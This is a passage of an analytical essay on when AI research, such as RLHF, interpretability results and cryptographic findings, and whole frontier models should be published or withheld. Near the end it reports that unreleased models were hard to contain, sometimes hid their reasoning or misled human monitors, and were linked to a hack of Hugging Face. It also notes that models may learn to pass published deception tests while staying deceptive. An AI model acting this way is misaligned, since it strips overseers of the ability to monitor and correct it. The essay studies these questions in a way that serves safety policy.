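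Defenders may also have the knowledge already. A company like Facebook employs AI researchers who could find the same result, and a warning is redundant if the danger is obvious. Otherwise, the benefit of publishing depends on how many people start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can spread. When the potential harm is larger, helping attackers and helping defenders both matter more.

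Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders by these standards, because attackers may well find the flaw themselves, while programmers can often fix it completely within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace all the locks in the system.

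AI misuse often resembles the problem with the locks, because it exploits habits that people cannot easily change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. No software update can change the fact that people recognize each other by voice. Machine-written text likewise exploits readers' assumption that a person wrote it. Zhang's remedy of public awareness might help, but it could also make people distrust true information.

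For GPT-2, this reasoning supports releasing sample texts, which help people build detectors, before releasing the weights. It doesn't establish how long to wait, and it doesn't account for publication by other researchers, which ended GPT-2's secrecy.

### When a defence already exists

A more recent decision to withhold research fits the framework better. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

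The US standards body NIST had already approved a defence in this case, "post-quantum" methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These rest on mathematics that the discoveries don't affect. Defenders need to know that they should switch to these methods, but not how the attack works, so publishing the details of the attack would mainly have helped attackers. Getting everyone to switch is the difficult part. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

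Secrecy may not last that long. Two companies had already found weaknesses independently, and they noted in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. But even a short delay is useful when defenders know what to do with it, and they knew much less about what to do with the delay in GPT-2's case.

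Anthropic had been more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little immediate risk, and it could help cryptographers decide which new methods to trust. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already choosing replacements for older methods.

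The December secrecy also hinders defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, so organizations that cannot replace everything at once know less about which systems to replace first.

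## Does secrecy help safety research more than it slows it?

Withholding a result helps safety if it delays capabilities research more than it delays safety research. This is plausible for methods that make training faster or cheaper, but doubtful for most safety research, because the known cases of safety work advancing capabilities are small or disputed, and safety researchers lose a good deal when they cannot see each other's work.

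### A simple model of the trade-off

Suppose publishing a result would bring capabilities research forward by *C* months and safety research forward by *S* months. Withholding it delays each field only if its researchers would not find the result anyway. If capabilities researchers would find it with probability *p*, and safety researchers with probability *q*, the average delays are *C*(1 − *p*) and *S*(1 − *q*) months. The table uses invented numbers, with *C* = 3 and *S* = 2, to show how much the delays depend on *p* and *q*.

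| Chance that capabilities researchers find it anyway | Chance that safety researchers find it anyway | Delay to capabilities | Delay to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 months | 1.0 month |
| 60% | 40% | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 80% | 40% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |

Suppose a published result would save capabilities researchers three months and safety researchers two, unless they found it independently. If each group has a 50% chance of finding it, withholding the result delays capabilities by an expected 1.5 months and safety by one. If the chances are 80% for capabilities and 40% for safety, the expected delays are 0.6 and 1.2 months, so withholding slows safety research twice as much, even though the result is more useful for capabilities. Unequal chances like these may be common, because far more people work on capabilities than on safety.

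The model assumes that the result is correct, but publishing it may let outsiders catch a mistake that its discoverers missed. The model also ignores the time that safety researchers spend finding the result for themselves, which they could have spent on something else.

The value of a month's delay also depends on when it comes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most effective safety work will come when people can study systems much closer to being dangerous. On that view, a month gained early is worth less than one gained late. He also expected some early delays to shrink, because people who underestimate what AI can do invest less for a while, then catch up quickly when they notice. One commenter replied that it would be better if everyone then decided not to rush.

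Delay also has a downside for people alive today. Bostrom pointed out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about present people, and expects advanced AI to save many of them, should count even a short delay as a serious harm.

### Learning from human feedback

Christiano was defending his own part in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a much-disputed case of capability spillover. In a typical version, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, thought researchers needed a basic way to train AI on human judgements before they could tackle tasks that humans judge badly. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

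Christiano argued that safety researchers usually add little to capabilities, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an accessible chatbot, released when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training it to imitate good sample dialogues, instead of using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), would have had a very similar effect. A critic in the comments thought ChatGPT couldn't have succeeded commercially without RLHF. The critic cited an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF and which behaved much worse.

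Neither side had a test that isolated the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3 trained on highly rated sample answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between the two was modest, but other commenters noted that OpenAI might also have changed the training data.

Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% increase in total investment might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, and his overall estimate for the ChatGPT release was one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra $10 billion would do three to five times as much to speed up advanced AI as other AI investment, and saw some chance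 of a far larger effect on competition between companies. These are guesses about a product, and RLHF was only partly responsible for its effects. They suggest that the spillover most likely brought advanced AI forward by weeks or months, not years.

Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that most work in science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner. People are often inconsistent about this. Someone who excuses a publication because capabilities researchers would soon have found the result must also ask how soon safety researchers would have found it.

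Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) counts RLHF as safety research, partly because later safety methods depended on it, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since RLHF also makes its products more useful, but later safety methods did depend on RLHF, and withholding it could have delayed them.

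### Interpretability and the Hungry Hungry Hippos

Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. A developer who understood a network well enough might be able to tell whether it was deceiving people, but might also see how to make it more capable.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) examines an architecture called H3, or "Hungry Hungry Hippos". Most language models use attention, which compares each word in a passage with the others, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. H3 largely replaces attention with a method whose computation grows only a little faster than the length. Its designers drew on an Anthropic paper about induction heads, which are parts of a network that look for an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. The paper helped them sketch how a small attention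 model could recall an item when shown the one paired with it. The developers of Hyena, a later architecture that built on H3, also credited interpretability research.

The case study's author doubted that H3 or Hyena would bring advanced AI much closer, but took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously because of them. One commenter replied that no capability advance credited to interpretability had yet contributed to the strongest models. H3 has since had more influence. The Mamba architecture reused parts of its design, and several companies have released models that combine Mamba with attention. It is unclear how much of this depended on the induction-heads paper, since H3's designers also built on earlier work of a different kind.

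Less formal studies of attention have had clearer effects. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on Stanford University's website, sustained work on oddities such as "attention sinks" (words that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean) has led to many fundamental improvements.

People who agreed that spillover happens still disagreed about whether to publish. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), one person argued that publishing clearly helps safety progress relative to capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. Another replied that interpretability was harmless only because it was still so weak. On this view, anyone who understands a network well enough to align it also understands it well enough to improve it, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide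 neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs.

A commenter on the H3 case argued for secrecy on the grounds that alignment is harder than capabilities and has fewer people working on it, so a general insight is more likely to end up advancing capabilities. But a harder problem can gain more from a new idea. Another commenter pointed out that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add nothing, while the first workable approach to a hard problem may help enormously.

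Secrecy would be especially harmful if interpretability improves mainly through shared tools. A commenter called 1a3orn compared interpretability to cars and programming libraries, which became good because many people used them, complained about them and made small changes. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily inspect the inside of their models in five years. A tool that stays within one organization misses most of these improvements, so judging each paper separately understates the harm of secrecy.

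Some safety results lose value when published, even if they reveal nothing about how to build stronger systems. If researchers publish a test for deception, developers may train their models against it, and the models may learn to pass it while remaining deceptive in other ways. The post under discussion therefore recommended keeping some tests in reserve. For research in general, it proposed showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

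### How Anthropic and Conjecture drew the line

In 2023 Anthropic regularly published safety research but generally didn't publish capabilities work, such as ways to make language models more efficient, because it did not want to speed up capabilities progress. It also delayed releasing the first version of Claude, which it had trained in the spring of 2022. The company used the model for safety research and began releasing it once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

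Deciding what to publish by type of research is simple, but it lets through safety research that also advances capabilities. RLHF and the induction-heads paper, for example, both belong to types of work that Anthropic regards as alignment research. Keeping papers private also does little to reduce competition between products. In a discussion of the policy, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter worried that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up AI progress by racing each other.

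Connor Leahy, who had earlier decided against publishing his full copy of GPT-2, headed Conjecture, an alignment company that classified its projects by what they might lead to. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) required any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities to begin as secret, known only to named people. Private projects were open to particular groups, and public ones to everyone. Private work could be published only if all project members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed.

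As well as covering new discoveries, the policy barred employees from revealing that Conjecture was interested in using a published technique to train networks faster. This was meant to avoid what Bostrom called attention hazards.

Conjecture justified its strictness by calculating how likely a group is to keep secrets. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to share sensitive results privately among safety researchers at many organizations, since 100 people with a 99% chance each would have only a 37% chance of keeping everything secret.

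The company acknowledged the drawbacks of secrecy, writing that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot" and that 99% of ideas are "brain food", valuable only when shared. Conjecture's rule could catch a dangerous insight from safety research that Anthropic's would miss, but it would also hide many harmless ideas. How much it slows research therefore depends on how quickly reviewers clear those ideas for release.

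### Openness about safety

Bostrom's analysis supports sharing safety results while guarding the methods for building powerful systems. He also thought openness about a developer's goals was plausibly good, but he was more worried about openness on source code and scientific findings, which could tighten the race to advanced AI. In a close race, a developer may be unable to pause or to adopt any safety measure that makes its system less effective. Bostrom imagined a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer could use it only with a large lead, or if its rivals accepted the same handicap. Sharing code could also lead several developers to build systems with the same flaw.

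When a company publishes a safety method, other developers can adopt it, so the method can protect more than the company's own systems. Openness about safety also helps with recruitment. Bostrom noted that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, partly because papers demonstrate their ability. In the interpretability debate, an academic at the University of Melbourne argued that academics will publish something either way, so persuading them to work on alignment can draw effort away from capabilities, even if some of their alignment work is also useful for capabilities.

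Competing companies still share some of this research. Staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked with researchers from universities and independent institutes on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which sets out the field's unsolved problems.

However, safety results cannot always be separated from training methods. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* (2023) argues that companies should disclose more about how they use RLHF and how they reduce its risks. This would give companies better incentives, help outsiders hold them accountable and let safety researchers track progress. But RLHF is a training method, so a detailed disclosure could help a rival build a better product. Companies might reduce this problem by giving the details to auditors instead of publishing them.

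Commercial secrecy can hold back findings that safety researchers need, and Google DeepMind is an example. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report at length. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing anything like the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

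Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made its Gemini models look bad. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

DeepMind's embargo on innovations might slow rivals, in line with differential intellectual progress, though Google could still use the innovations itself. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Iris.ai's CEO objected that the rules would stifle innovation. For someone who wants capabilities to advance more slowly, that effect counts partly in the rules' favour.

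Hiding a model's weaknesses is much harder to defend on safety grounds. A paper showing that Gemini does worse than a competitor probably does little to help capabilities researchers, but users and safety researchers can learn from it where the model fails. A short delay can be reasonable while a developer fixes a flaw that attackers could exploit, but avoiding embarrassment isn't a comparable reason. The accounts come from unnamed researchers and don't establish how many such papers DeepMind withheld, but they describe a pressure that any company with a product would face.

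### Models that stay inside the company

By late 2026 the dispute extended to whole models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some favoured a compromise in which outsiders would benefit from the models only through products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics and business.

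An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and included how it used models itself. It added that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security.

Anthropic's reply is convincing for dangers that arise inside a company. Keeping a model internal stops most outsiders from misusing it, but its developer can still lose control of it. Sources told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misled human monitors about it. Unreleased models had also caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face.

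Internal-only use may also do little to slow capabilities, because a company that withholds a model can still use it for AI research and build a stronger successor. Secrecy could preserve the kind of lead that Bostrom thought a careful developer might use to pause. But employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. If they did, a lead would let the company move further ahead in private.

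Secrecy would cut outside safety researchers off from the systems that most need checking. In 2023 Anthropic said that effective safety research on large models requires more than sending them questions, and that it had to develop the systems itself to work on interpretability, further training and reinforcement learning. Products confined to a few fields would probably give outsiders even less to work with.

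Companies could give selected evaluators deeper access under confidentiality agreements, as already proposed for tests of dangerous capabilities. The evaluators could check a company's safety claims without revealing its training methods to rivals. Other safety researchers would benefit much less unless the evaluators could publish their findings, including those that embarrassed the company.
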